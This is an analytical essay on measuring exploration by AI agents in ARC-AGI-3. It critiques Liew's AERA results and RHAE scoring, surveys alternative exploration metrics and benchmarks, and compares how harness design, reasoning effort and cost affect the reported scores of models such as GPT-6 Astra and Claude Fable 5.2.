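ReAct is a common design in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting, with no separate exploration phase. It solved twice as many games as AERA with the same small model, even though in ten of the 25 games it tried an action that doesn't exist. Liew warns that the comparison may be unfair, because ReAct could explore throughout its 50 actions while AERA had one exploratory action and up to 49 for execution. But both had the same total, and the theory is about how to divide it. If anything, the result supports mixing exploration with execution, as the bandit results did.

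### What the scores count

AERA's scores are all multiples of 0.2645 on the five games and of 0.0529 on the 25 games. Each number is 1.3225, the square of 1.15, divided by the number of games. AERA therefore received the maximum for every game it solved and nothing for the rest. Its RHAE depends only on how many games it solved, so it can't show a penalty of any order for inefficiency. ReAct's 0.388 is not a multiple of 0.0529, so at least one of its eight wins earned less than the maximum.

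ARC Prize's official rules cap each game's score at 100%, so no game can score 1.3225. Under that cap, four perfect games out of 25 would give 16%, less than the 21% Liew reports.

It is also doubtful that AERA finished these games. It solved ft09, a pattern-matching puzzle, in every one of the eight runs, and Liew notes that this took a single action. According to ARC Prize's table of human plays, ft09 has six levels, and two of the ten people who tried it never completed the first. One action can complete one level at most. If each of AERA's four solved games was really one completed level, the official score would be no higher than

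(1/21 + 1/28 + 1/36 + 1/36) / 25 ≈ 0.56%

where 21, 28 and 36 are the total level weights of games with six, seven and eight levels.

A win on the first action also provides no evidence about learning, because the agent has not yet observed the result of any action. Liew describes AERA's most reliable success, the win on ft09, as accidental.

The paper also reports that a different program, a breadth-first search that tries short action sequences before longer ones, scored 0.30 on the 55 hidden competition games. Liew compares this score directly with AERA's 0.21, as if it meant 30%, but it probably means 0.30%. The leaderboard appears to run from 0 to 100, since Frieder reports a competition score of 75.56 for a much stronger agent and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the winning score as 72.56%. On either scale, a systematic search's score is poor evidence for an agent that forms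 hypotheses about the rules.

### Do trivial strategies beat every public game?

Liew's most striking empirical claim is that non-intelligent strategies can win all 25 public games, and that these games therefore can't measure exploration.

| Strategy, according to Liew | Games |
|---|---|
| One action, without looking | 10 |
| One particular action, after seeing what it does | 5 |
| One key, pressed 30 times or more | 1 |
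| Varied exploration by the ReAct agent | 1 |
| One action, repeated 50 to 200 times | 8 |

Even on this account, six games reward exploration. In the second group, the model chose the winning action only after seeing its effect, and in the fourth, it had to vary what it tried.

The Foundation's random-play checks should have caught many wins of this kind. Every level after the first had to withstand a million random actions. *ARC-AGI-3* also describes a shorter run of up to 50,000 steps in which no level may be won by accident. The Foundation runs another million steps across all levels to find crashes and rare faults. It limits random wins to one in 10,000 tries, and estimates the odds by mapping the positions a player can reach in a level.

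The Foundation doesn't seem to have applied these rules strictly to first levels. The same document acknowledges that random agents sometimes complete them. Random play wins the first level of the public game ls20, for example, once in 355 tries. It is therefore quite possible that a single lucky press completes a first level, but much harder to believe that one wins a later level. Even if the winning press had to be a click on one particular cell out of 4,096, a million random actions would include about 35 such clicks, assuming that one action in seven is a click.

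However, a random player almost never presses the same key 50 times in a row, so the random-play checks are weak evidence about the eight games in the last row. The structure of the games is better evidence. Liew reports that pressing one key 129 times wins ls20, which has seven levels. But the player has to steer an object and match a symbol, which is hardly possible by moving in only one direction. The player has three lives in the first level, and 129 is three times 43, so the run may have used up its lives, and Liew's program may have recorded the end of the game as a win. This is only a guess, but a replay would show whether it is right.

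Stronger agents also had trouble with games on Liew's list. One is cd82, which Liew places among the games that can be won with a single action after seeing its effect. OpenAI chose this game to show the benefit of its own harness because no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past level one. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a frontier model in a custom harness that completed 113 of 182 public levels but finished only seven of the 25 games. If repeating one action were enough to win whole games, these agents and the human players should have discovered this more often, although an agent can miss an easy trick.

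The result from Liew's own random player supports the same conclusion. It won no games with 200 actions in each, although ten games can supposedly be won with one blind action. If each game has seven kinds of action and the winning one works only as the first move, a random player has about a one-in-five chance of missing all ten wins. If the winning action also works later, missing all ten in 200 actions per game is almost impossible. The win could instead depend on where the player clicks, but then the action isn't blind.

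Some of the reported wins may be false. Liew found that an error in the game software could reach the agent as a win, and that this happened in 18 of the 25 games on a local copy. Liew disclosed the fault, left it out of the score comparisons, and recommended that ARC Prize fix it. According to the paper, AERA's runs used only valid actions. But the affected games include ft09, r11l and lp85, all of which AERA solved in some runs. Someone should replay the winning runs and check how many levels each one completed before anyone treats these results as evidence about exploration.

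### What survives

The arithmetic of the two-rule environment is correct. If a test takes one action and a wrong guess wastes a hundred, an agent should test first, and a score based on actions will usually reward it for testing. RHAE therefore encourages exploration indirectly, when what the agent learns saves more actions than the exploration took.

Separating exploration, verification and planning is also a reasonable way to build an agent. Frieder's competition agent takes a similar approach and does it far better, without a learned exploration policy. Frieder credits its score to many design choices together.

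Later results weaken Liew's broader argument that training language models to predict text doesn't teach them to explore before they commit, and that AERA supplies the missing mechanism. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward its own notes but has no exploration phase like AERA's. By December, according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% on the standard setup.

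The warning about the public games is sound, though for different reasons. Anyone can score well on known games without exploring, whether or not a single key wins them. The Foundation gives a similar warning in *ARC-AGI-3*, and it released a program that gets 100% on all 25 games by replaying human solutions. A prize-winning competitor also told ARC Prize that local tests on the public games were an unreliable guide to the leaderboard.

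An evaluator could also still measure a speed–depth frontier by plotting each agent's number of actions against what it has learned and identifying the undominated agents. This would require a measure of learning that doesn't depend on the action count.

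## Measuring exploration apart from the number of actions

Someone who pushes the same block five times may be running an experiment, carrying out a solution or sticking to a wrong idea. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) note in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* that ARC Prize's published human replays show what people did but not why. They recorded 64 people thinking aloud while playing the 25 public games, then used a language model to sort stretches of play by whether the player was pursuing a goal, gathering information or both.

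An agent can also label its own actions. *Twin* (2026) describes an agent that builds a simulation of each game and marks every action as either a step in a plan it has tested in the simulation or a deliberate probe. Probes made up 7.1% of its 11,562 actions on the public games. They made up 19.1% of actions on first levels and 5.3% on second levels. Nineteen out of twenty probes tested how the game works, and the rest looked for the goal.

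The 7.1% understates how often this agent learned something. When a step in a plan had an unexpected result, the agent stopped and used the failed prediction to repair its simulation, but the step didn't count as a probe. *Tycho* (2026) describes actions in the game ka59 that both test an uncertain rule and bring the player closer to the goal. Even perfect labels would only show the number of exploratory actions, not how much the agent learned from them.

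### Subtracting the best possible play

*ARC-AGI-3* estimates how many actions go into learning a game by comparing two counts. The optimal playthrough is an estimate of the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands the game. The best first-run playthrough is the sum of the lowest action counts that any newcomer achieved on each level. The Foundation attributes the difference to exploration and learning the rules.

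This method needs only action counts and a good solution to compare them with. On the six-switch panel, where the optimum is seven presses, learning took the careful player six extra presses and the hasty player two. The careful player identified twice as many switches with three times as many extra presses, but the subtraction measures only the extra presses. A newcomer who happened to press the right switches in the right order would have a difference of zero, whatever they had learned.

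The best first-run playthrough can also combine results that no single player could have achieved:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal playthrough | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Player A | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Player B | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Best first run on each level | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Suppose player A rushed through the first level and needed more actions on the second as a result, while player B explored early and benefited later. The composite combines A's first level with B's second, giving a total of eight actions above the optimum for learning, although B needed 23 and A needed 28. The composite falls as more players are added, because someone is likely to be lucky on each level. The median player would give a more typical figure.

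The difference also includes everything else that separates a newcomer from an expert, such as slips and clumsy plans by a player who knows the rules. It can also reflect bad luck. On one level, ARC Prize found that an uninformed early choice could put the lowest count out of reach. An evaluator could reduce these effects by having the same agent play a game twice and subtracting the second count from the first, so that habitual planning mistakes mostly cancel out. But if the agent simply replays its recorded moves, the second count would reflect its memory rather than its understanding of the game.

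### Information gain

Liew's Depth is based on entropy, the agent's uncertainty about the rules. If an agent gives its candidate rules the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Information gain is the drop in entropy, H, after an observation. For eight equally likely rules, H is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Once the agent knows the true rule, H is 0, so it has gained 3 bits. In the eight-rule puzzle, the agent gains one bit per probe, or half a bit per action.

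An agent that begins with a good guess has less to learn. If it gives one rule a probability of 90% and divides the rest equally among the other seven, its entropy is only 0.75 bits. Now suppose an observation rules out the favourite. The other seven rules are equally likely, so the entropy rises to 2.81 bits. The information gain is negative, even though the agent has just discovered that it was wrong. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring how far the probabilities moved instead. The usual measure is relative entropy,

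Σ qᵢ log₂ (qᵢ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ are the old probabilities and qᵢ the new ones. Here it gives log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The two measures agree on average over all the results the agent expects, but they can differ a lot for a single observation.

Updating the probabilities is easy in a game without randomness. As *Memento 3* (2026) describes for ARC-AGI-3, observations rule out the models they contradict and leave the relative odds of the rest unchanged. If three models have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and an observation rules out the first, the other two rise to 60% and 40%.

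Getting the list and the probabilities is hard. A language model states its hypotheses in words, and two sentences may describe the same rule or overlapping ones. The true rule may be missing from the list. Even if the model attaches percentages to its hypotheses, its next actions may not be consistent with them. AERA uses the length of a text field as a substitute for entropy, but that length doesn't measure beliefs about the rules.

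Vague hypotheses are another problem. One player recorded by Liu and colleagues described an enemy as following the player's path, without saying how far behind. This was enough to plan a detour that would lure the enemy away, but the description fits many exact rules and gives no way to tell how likely each one is. Liu and colleagues found such descriptions in half of the 144 human runs, all of them successful, and in 17 of 119 successful runs by language-model agents. Agents that write their hypotheses as programs avoid this vagueness, but someone still has to assign each program an initial probability.

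The number of bits also doesn't measure how useful the information is. The same three bits in the eight-rule puzzle save 3.5 actions on average if a mistake wastes four actions, and 8.75 if it wastes ten. Finding out which of 1,024 wallpaper patterns decorates a level would provide ten bits but might save no actions.

An agent in *OPINE-World* similarly kept trying new ways of docking pieces together in a game where the winning move was of a different kind. At step 928, it recorded one such approach as false in its notes, but by step 972 it was docking pieces again. Each failure ruled something out without bringing the agent closer to the missing rule. The study also found cases where directing an agent towards poorly understood interactions used up its budget without resolving anything it needed to progress.

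### Errors that show in an agent's path

An evaluator can detect an agent's wasted actions without seeing its beliefs. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*. The agent walks on a grid map and sees only its current cell and the directions in which it can move. Some cells contain tasks with meaningless names such as D7UX. One task is the goal, and many tasks require the agent to complete others first. The agent finds a task only by stepping on its cell, and it has to come back later if it hasn't yet completed the required tasks.

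A task is ready once the agent has found it and met its requirements. From the agent's path alone, the evaluator can work out which tasks are ready and which reachable cells the agent hasn't visited. This determines what a sensible agent might do next, and which kind of error it makes if it does something else:

| Situation | Sensible destinations | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Unvisited cells | Exploration |
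| The goal is ready | The goal | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are ready, no unvisited cells left | Ready tasks | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are ready, unvisited cells left | Either | Both |

A move is an error if it doesn't bring the agent closer to any sensible destination. This rule isn't enough when there are destinations on both sides, because an agent could then pace back and forth forever and always be getting closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore look at the path since the agent last completed a task or entered a new cell, and calculate

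S = c + e + n.

Here c is the number of independent loops in the path, e counts steps between the same two cells beyond the second, and n counts visits to the same cell beyond the second. The allowance of two comes from the theory of maze searching, where even a good explorer may have to walk along a passage once in each direction. If an agent steps from a familiar junction to one side, returns, steps to the other side and returns again, the last step is an error because it is the third visit to the junction. When there are several destinations, a move that increases S is also an error.

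Each error rate is the number of errors of one type divided by the number of steps at which that type of error was possible. Park and colleagues tested 13 models on maps of different sizes and layouts. The logarithm of the exploration error rate explained almost all of the variation in success between models (R² = 0.947), while exploitation errors explained almost none (R² = 0.006). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but in the second half of a run, Claude tended to head straight for the goal, while Gemini visited more new cells on the way.

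Park and colleagues improved the harness by adding a summary of the visited cells, the unvisited neighbours and the tasks that were ready. With the summary, GPT-4.1's exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053, its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its successful runs took 66 steps on average instead of 93. The summary contained nothing the model hadn't already seen, so much of its apparently poor exploration was probably due to poor record-keeping.

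The link between exploration and success is partly built into the task, because an agent can't reach a goal it hasn't found. The error rates also depend on the situations each agent gets itself into, so Park and colleagues advise against using them alone to rank agents. And the formula never counts entering a new cell as an error, even if the goal is ready and lies in the opposite direction.

The method is hard to transfer to ARC-AGI-3, where much of what the player doesn't know is about things already in view, such as what a blue square does. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) has a looser rule for agents that work with files and commands. A reasonable attempt that fails counts as exploratory if the failure is informative, but further attempts in a direction the agent has already ruled out count as noise. This rule covers many more tasks, but someone has to judge which attempts were reasonable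 and which failures were informative.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) tests exploration and exploitation on different bandit tasks, so a single regret figure doesn't have to measure both. The paper finds that reasoning models are the most promising for exploitation, but still too slow or expensive for many practical uses.

### Tests after free exploration

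*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds, to test what agents have learned by exploring. The agent first explores a world with no goal or reward, and can reset it any number of times. It knows what type of test is coming and decides when it is ready to take it.

There are three types of test. In the first, the agent watches a recording with parts hidden and chooses the missing part of the last picture from six options. In the second, it plays a version of the world in which a rule changes, and has to say when the change happens. In the third, it has to bring part of the grid into a given state without resetting.

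The human score was 90.2%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the five models in the main experiment, with 27.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 39.9%. About twenty people tried each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of their scores to represent someone who was making an effort, so the human score doesn't describe an average person. Each model had one attempt. The models are now old, and newer ones have done far better on ARC-AGI-3.

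A good test score doesn't always require knowledge. Guessing gives the right picture one time in six. A player that pressed keys at random reached the planning goal about 40% of the time within 1,000 steps, more often than any of the five original models, although the models were free to give up earlier. An agent can also know the rules and still score poorly. A program with access to the true rules of every world still had to cope with randomness and plan many moves ahead, and it did worse than the human aggregate on all three types of test.

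Because Warrier and colleagues know the rules of each world, they can also check which ones took effect while the agent was exploring. People saw 92.5% of the rules take effect, and the five original models saw between 69% and 83%. Each model tended to score higher in worlds where it had seen more of the rules, but the correlations were modest (0.29 to 0.40). Coverage measures how much evidence an agent has collected, but agents also differ in how well they use it. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, saw more of the rules than o3 but scored slightly lower.

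Liu and colleagues have since done something similar for ARC-AGI-3. They listed 354 mechanisms in the public games and added code that detects when each one first takes effect. They compared that moment with when the player first described the mechanism correctly. In 4% of cases, people recognised a mechanism before it had taken effect, for example by guessing that a green square was the goal. For five language-model agents, the figure was between 7% and 11%. This comes closer to measuring depth of exploration than coverage does, but it depends on what players choose to say, and the human data include only successful runs.

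People in AutumnBench often used resets as controlled experiments. After a reset, they tended to repeat much of what they had just done, presumably to see what a small change would do. Their actions before and after a reset had an average similarity of 0.64 (1 means identical sequences), compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. This is good experimental practice, and AutumnBench doesn't penalize it. In ARC-AGI-3, the reset and every repeated action would lower the score.

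*ExplorationBench* (2026) also lets agents choose their own probes and then gives them unseen tasks after the interaction ends. Its worlds follow rules that conflict with what a model would have learned in training, which makes the benchmark harder to pass by relying on prior knowledge. It measures agents at a series of milestones.

AutumnBench sets no limit on exploration, so its scores don't show how efficiently an agent learned. An evaluator who also counted the actions each agent took before the test could plot that count against the score and get a frontier close to the one Liew had in mind.

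### Counting discoveries

When a task has no final goal, an evaluator can count what the agent discovers. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, used the video game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to create new ones, such as steam. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (about one in 75) produce anything.

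Pan and colleagues gave each model 500 attempts and compared the results with those of 29,493 human players:

| Player | Average number of elements after 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

Pan and colleagues also examined how players chose elements. Players can try elements they have rarely used, or they can prefer elements likely to lead to many others, which the paper calls empowerment. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People used both strategies, while the models other than o1 relied almost entirely on trying rarely used elements. When their sampling was made more random, these models tried more new pairs, but most of those pairs failed.

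The title refers to what Pan and colleagues found inside the Llama models. In the 70B version, the activity that best matched the model's choices was in layer 1, the best match for how rarely it had used an element was in layer 2, and the best match for empowerment came only in layer 72. They conclude that the model chooses before it has computed which elements are promising. This reading of the correlations is plausible, but they acknowledge that the cause remains unclear.

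The paper's title was too broad even when it came out. o1, which reasons at length before answering, found four times as many elements as people did, and another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came close to the human level. The finding of poor exploration therefore applies to models from 2024 that answer without such reasoning. Most leading models now reason before they act, and the recent ARC-AGI-3 scores would be hard to explain if these models still explored as poorly as GPT-4o did in this study.

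Counting discoveries is also an imperfect way to measure exploration. Little Alchemy 2 follows everyday associations, and players have published lists of its combinations online, so a model may partly be remembering answers. Park and colleagues used meaningless names in their tasks to prevent this. When they used the names of pasta ingredients and dishes instead, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25%. A discovery count also gives "alien" and "human" the same value, although "human" leads to many more discoveries.

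### The cost of a probe

None of these measures shows how dangerous it was to obtain the knowledge. In an action count, a key press that the player can undo counts the same as a step that loses the level. *ARC-AGI-3* presents its count as a measure of risk too, on the grounds that fewer actions mean "lower exposure to environmental hazards". But some actions are more dangerous than others, and careful agents often use extra actions to avoid danger.

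Suppose the direct route to a goal takes 12 actions and crosses an unfamiliar tile with a one in four chance of ending the level. An agent that first uses eight actions to test the tile safely finishes in 20. If a loss is as bad as k extra actions, the direct route averages the equivalent of 12 + k/4 actions, so the test is worthwhile only if k is above 32. In a game where a loss means a reset and a dozen repeated moves, k is about 13, and the direct route is better. If the loss is a deleted file or a broken robot arm, k may be in the thousands.

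The action count includes the moves an agent needs to recover from a mistake, but the number of those moves depends on when the mistake happens as well as how serious it is. Losing a level on the third action adds only a few actions to the total, while losing it the same way on the fortieth can add more than forty. A mistake the agent can never undo may add just one. An evaluator could report lost levels and irreversible moves beside an action count, much as Anderson and colleagues suggest doing with a robot's collisions.

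## Computation and tools that take the place of actions

An action count also leaves out the thinking and computing that an agent does between actions. An agent that computes more can finish in fewer actions than an equally well-informed agent that acts on its first idea.

Suppose a puzzle has four kinds of move and its only solution is ten moves long. There are about a million (4¹⁰) sequences of that length, far too many to try in the game. An agent that has learned what the four moves do can write a simulator, which is a program that reproduces the game's rules. It can try all the sequences in the simulator in a few seconds, then submit the ten moves that work. If the agent took 12 actions to learn the rules, it uses 22 in all.

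The simulator doesn't save the agent those first 12 actions, because it contains only rules that the agent has observed or guessed. Computation mostly replaces the detours and failed plans that would otherwise follow once the agent has learned the rules. It can also reduce exploration if the agent chooses its probes carefully or notices more in each picture, but the agent can't work out what an untouched switch does by thinking alone.

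ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra records what it knows about a game in a shorthand it invents on the spot. In one game, its notes listed the cell to click for each operation, the current length of each mechanism and the steps of an unfinished plan. In PRO-LONG, a research harness that let it run code, Astra also wrote simulators. For tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, it began with a pathfinding program, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened in the game. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, reports that its agent wrote 734 scripts over 25 games, about 29 per game.

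Models can score well without running code, however. ARC Prize by default gives the models it tests no code execution or other added tools, and Astra still scored 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra at six settings

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

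| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

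On the Standard harness, "max" has both the highest score and the lowest cost, so it dominates the other five settings. A user who cares only about score and cost has no trade-off to make. If "max" were unavailable, "xhigh" would dominate the remaining four.

With the Provider Adapter, only "max" and "high" are undominated. Going from "max" to "high" costs $1,485 more and adds 1.3 points, or about $1,140 per point. ARC Prize ran each setting only once, so the extra points may be due to chance.

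Every Provider Adapter setting also dominates every Standard setting. The lowest score with the adapter is 34 points above the highest without it, and the most expensive run with it cost $2,641 less than the cheapest without it. Raising the effort from "none" to "max" adds 27.5 points on the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the adapter, where there was little left to gain.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and joins each model's points at different levels of reasoning. It describes the typical line as levelling off as thinking time increases. With the adapter, Astra's costs fall with each increase in reasoning level from "none" to "max", although most people would expect better results to cost more. On the Standard harness, they fall at every step except from "low" to "medium".

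The twelve runs cost $358,503 in total at retail prices. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000, and according to the leaderboard's notes, it shows only systems below that amount. But even the cheapest Astra run cost $17,332. ARC Prize has presumably made an exception or not updated the rule.

### Why more thinking can cost less

A provider charges for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and in a long game the model reads its history again before every action. If an agent takes a actions, reads r dollars' worth of text before each one and writes t dollars' worth, the run costs

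a × (r + t).

More thinking raises t, but it lowers the total if it reduces a by enough.

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra costs $10 per million tokens it reads and $50 per million it writes. A picture in ARC-AGI-3 has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI notes that its models read these grids at about one token per character, so a history of ten pictures costs about $0.41 to read. Each action then costs $0.42 if the agent thinks for 200 tokens first, and $0.51 if it thinks for 2,000. The run with more thinking is cheaper if it needs at least 18% fewer actions.

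Providers often charge less for text a model has read before. With a 90% discount on the history, the two agents would cost about $0.05 and $0.14 per action, and the one that thinks more would have to take 64% fewer actions than the other to break even. Whether extra thinking saves money depends on the provider's prices as well as the model.

Failing a level also uses many actions, because the Foundation lets an agent continue until it has used five times the human baseline on that level. Suppose a game has six levels, each with a baseline of 50 actions, and an agent needs 25 actions for every level it can solve.

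| Where the agent gets stuck | Actions in the whole game |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 150 |
| Level 6 | 375 |
| Level 3 | 300 |
| Level 1 | 250 |

An agent that solves the whole game costs the least to run. Among agents that fail, one that fails early costs less than one that fails late, because it plays fewer levels. This may explain why Astra's "low" setting had the worst score on the Standard harness but cost less than "none", "medium" and "high". ARC Prize's table doesn't include the number of actions at each setting, so this is a conjecture.

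ARC Prize doesn't explain why "none" scored twice as much as "low" on the Standard harness, and the reason is less clear. Perhaps at "none" the model works things out in its visible notes, which the harness carries forward, while at "low" it does some of that work in hidden reasoning, which the harness doesn't preserve. At higher settings, the model may reason well enough to make up for the loss. The Provider Adapter results fit this explanation, since "low" scores slightly better than "none" when hidden reasoning is preserved. But a single bad run at "low" could also explain the gap on the Standard harness. Comparing the length and content of the notes at the two settings would help decide between these explanations.

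### Memory and repeated exploration

OpenAI found a more direct link between memory and wasted work when it studied GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores in July 2026. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had access to its earlier moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to reinterpret the game each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

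At 4,096 characters per picture, that limit leaves room for about 42 pictures. A player who needs 50 actions for a late level would lose the level's first pictures before finishing it, along with everything from earlier levels. An agent that has forgotten what a key does must either press it again or act without knowing, so poor memory looks like poor exploration in an action count.

When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. Unlike Astra at "max", Sol became cheaper to run by reasoning less before each action, because it no longer had to reconstruct its earlier reasoning.

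ARC Prize saw a similar reduction with Astra. Over 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. If Astra played all 80 public and semi-private games at all six settings, the 167 are about a third of the 480 combinations. They exclude every game that the Standard harness failed to solve, so the figures don't show how the harnesses compare on the hardest games.

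### Fewer actions than people

At "max" with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. RHAE reflects little of this because level scores are capped.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. It still finds this with brute-force methods, but frontier models now show what it calls a "more binary-like pattern". Once a model has identified how a game works, it generally solves it in a number of actions within the human range. If this holds for frontier models in general, their scores differ mostly because of which levels they complete, rather than how many actions they take on those levels.

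People and models play the same games with the same keys and clicks, without instructions. ARC Prize sets the PRO-LONG results apart because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Part of that objection also applies to the other harnesses, because a model on the Standard harness keeps written notes and a model with the Provider Adapter keeps its earlier reasoning. The human players also had to stop after 30 minutes.

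Astra needed less experience of each game than a typical successful human player, but it was much more expensive. Its run at "max" with the adapter cost an average of about $315 for each of the 55 semi-private games, roughly 25 times the $12.78 that ARC Prize estimates for a human attempt before bonuses.

### One model in several harnesses

Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 public games show how much a harness can add to a model's performance. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with Schema, a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan.

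| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness, July 2026 | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness with retained reasoning and summaries | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. The same model therefore scores either well below or far above that average, depending on the harness.

Schema's score benefits from a retry rule that the other results didn't use. Sol played first at "xhigh", and if it scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues ran the game again at "max" and kept the higher score. An agent with an even chance of scoring 100 or 60 on each attempt would average 80 with one attempt per game and 90 under this rule, without playing any better. The score also leaves out the actions taken in the discarded attempt. Schema's score is so high that the rule can't account for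 most of its lead over OpenAI's harness, but the rule makes the exact figure hard to compare.

NVIDIA reports a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from a baseline of 30% to 100% in its own agent system, AVO. The baseline matches the 30.16% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives for the semi-private games, but AVO played the public ones. ARC Prize also tested Opus 5 only at the "high" setting because the testing window was short. AVO clearly helped the model a great deal, but the 70-point difference reflects both the system and the change of games.

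*Continual Harness* (sethkarten) gives a more controlled comparison by testing two harnesses with the same model and the same interface to the public games. Continual Harness scored 20.54% for $774, and Hermes scored 8.25% for $5,674. Continual Harness therefore dominates Hermes on score and cost. It cost about $38 per point, compared with $688 for Hermes.

Harnesses with similar scores near the top of the scale can differ in how many tokens they use. According to Strands Agents, the PRO-LONG research found that PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than the specialised harnesses Schema and WorldModeler, with similar scores. PRO-LONG keeps the full history in a log outside the model's context and retrieves only the parts the model needs. For choosing among these harnesses, the token counts would be more useful than the scores.

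Notes can also pass from one model to another. Agno, a company that makes software for building agents, let Gemini 3.7 Flash play once without help and once with notes based on another model's play:

| Player | Score | Tokens written per game |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash without notes | 37.33 | 195,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash with notes | 96.42 | 65,000 |
| GPT-5.6 with notes | 100.00 | 80,000 |

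Agno describes Flash as three times cheaper with the notes. That figure excludes the cost of the play that produced the notes, in which another agent had already done much of the exploring. Producing them may be worthwhile for someone who will play the same games many times, but a score obtained with the notes doesn't show how quickly Flash can learn an unfamiliar game.

### The Kaggle competition: fixed hardware and time

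Competitions can also limit the computing resources available to entries. The yearly ARC Prize contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, lets entrants design both the model and the harness but runs every entry offline, with limited hardware and time. Frieder's entry had one RTX PRO 6000 graphics card for nine hours. If it played 55 games, it had slightly under ten minutes per game.

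Under these conditions, computation doesn't add to the action count, but it does take time, and much of Frieder's work went into fitting more computation into the nine hours. The model has 176 billion parameters. Frieder removed some of its specialised parts, stored the others at three bits per number, and used a smaller model to draft text for the large one to check. The system also avoided rereading the same history after each tool call. The entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

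Tufa Labs had also won the contest's first milestone prize in June, with an agent called The Duck. ARC Prize describes The Duck as a model with 27 billion parameters that plays by writing and running Python, and keeps only its instructions and recent messages. Losing older messages in this way hurt Sol's performance, but The Duck can store information from them in a running Python session. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse, and credited its progress to better models and the use of images. The best run of the third-placed entry likewise used a profile with all of its extra machinery switched off. These cases suggest that more elaborate harnesses are not always better.

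### Does the harness belong to what is measured?

By late 2026, the choice of harness could change which model looked best. The Standard harness scores in this table come from Faisal, except for GPT-6 Astra's, which ARC Prize published. The other column comes from the Foundation's ARC Prize results page, which doesn't label the harness, but its figures for the GPT models and Gemini 4 Argon match the Provider Adapter results.

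| Model | Standard harness | Score on the results page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |

Gemini 4 Carbon is listed at 99.09% on the results page. If both columns count as measures, neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 ranks above the other, because each leads in one. The gap between Fable and Argon is 31 points on the Standard harness but a quarter of a point on the results page.

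ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare providers on equal terms. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. A model that succeeds only with elaborate software around it may owe much of its success to the people who wrote that software. If they build knowledge of how such games work into the harness, the model has less to discover.

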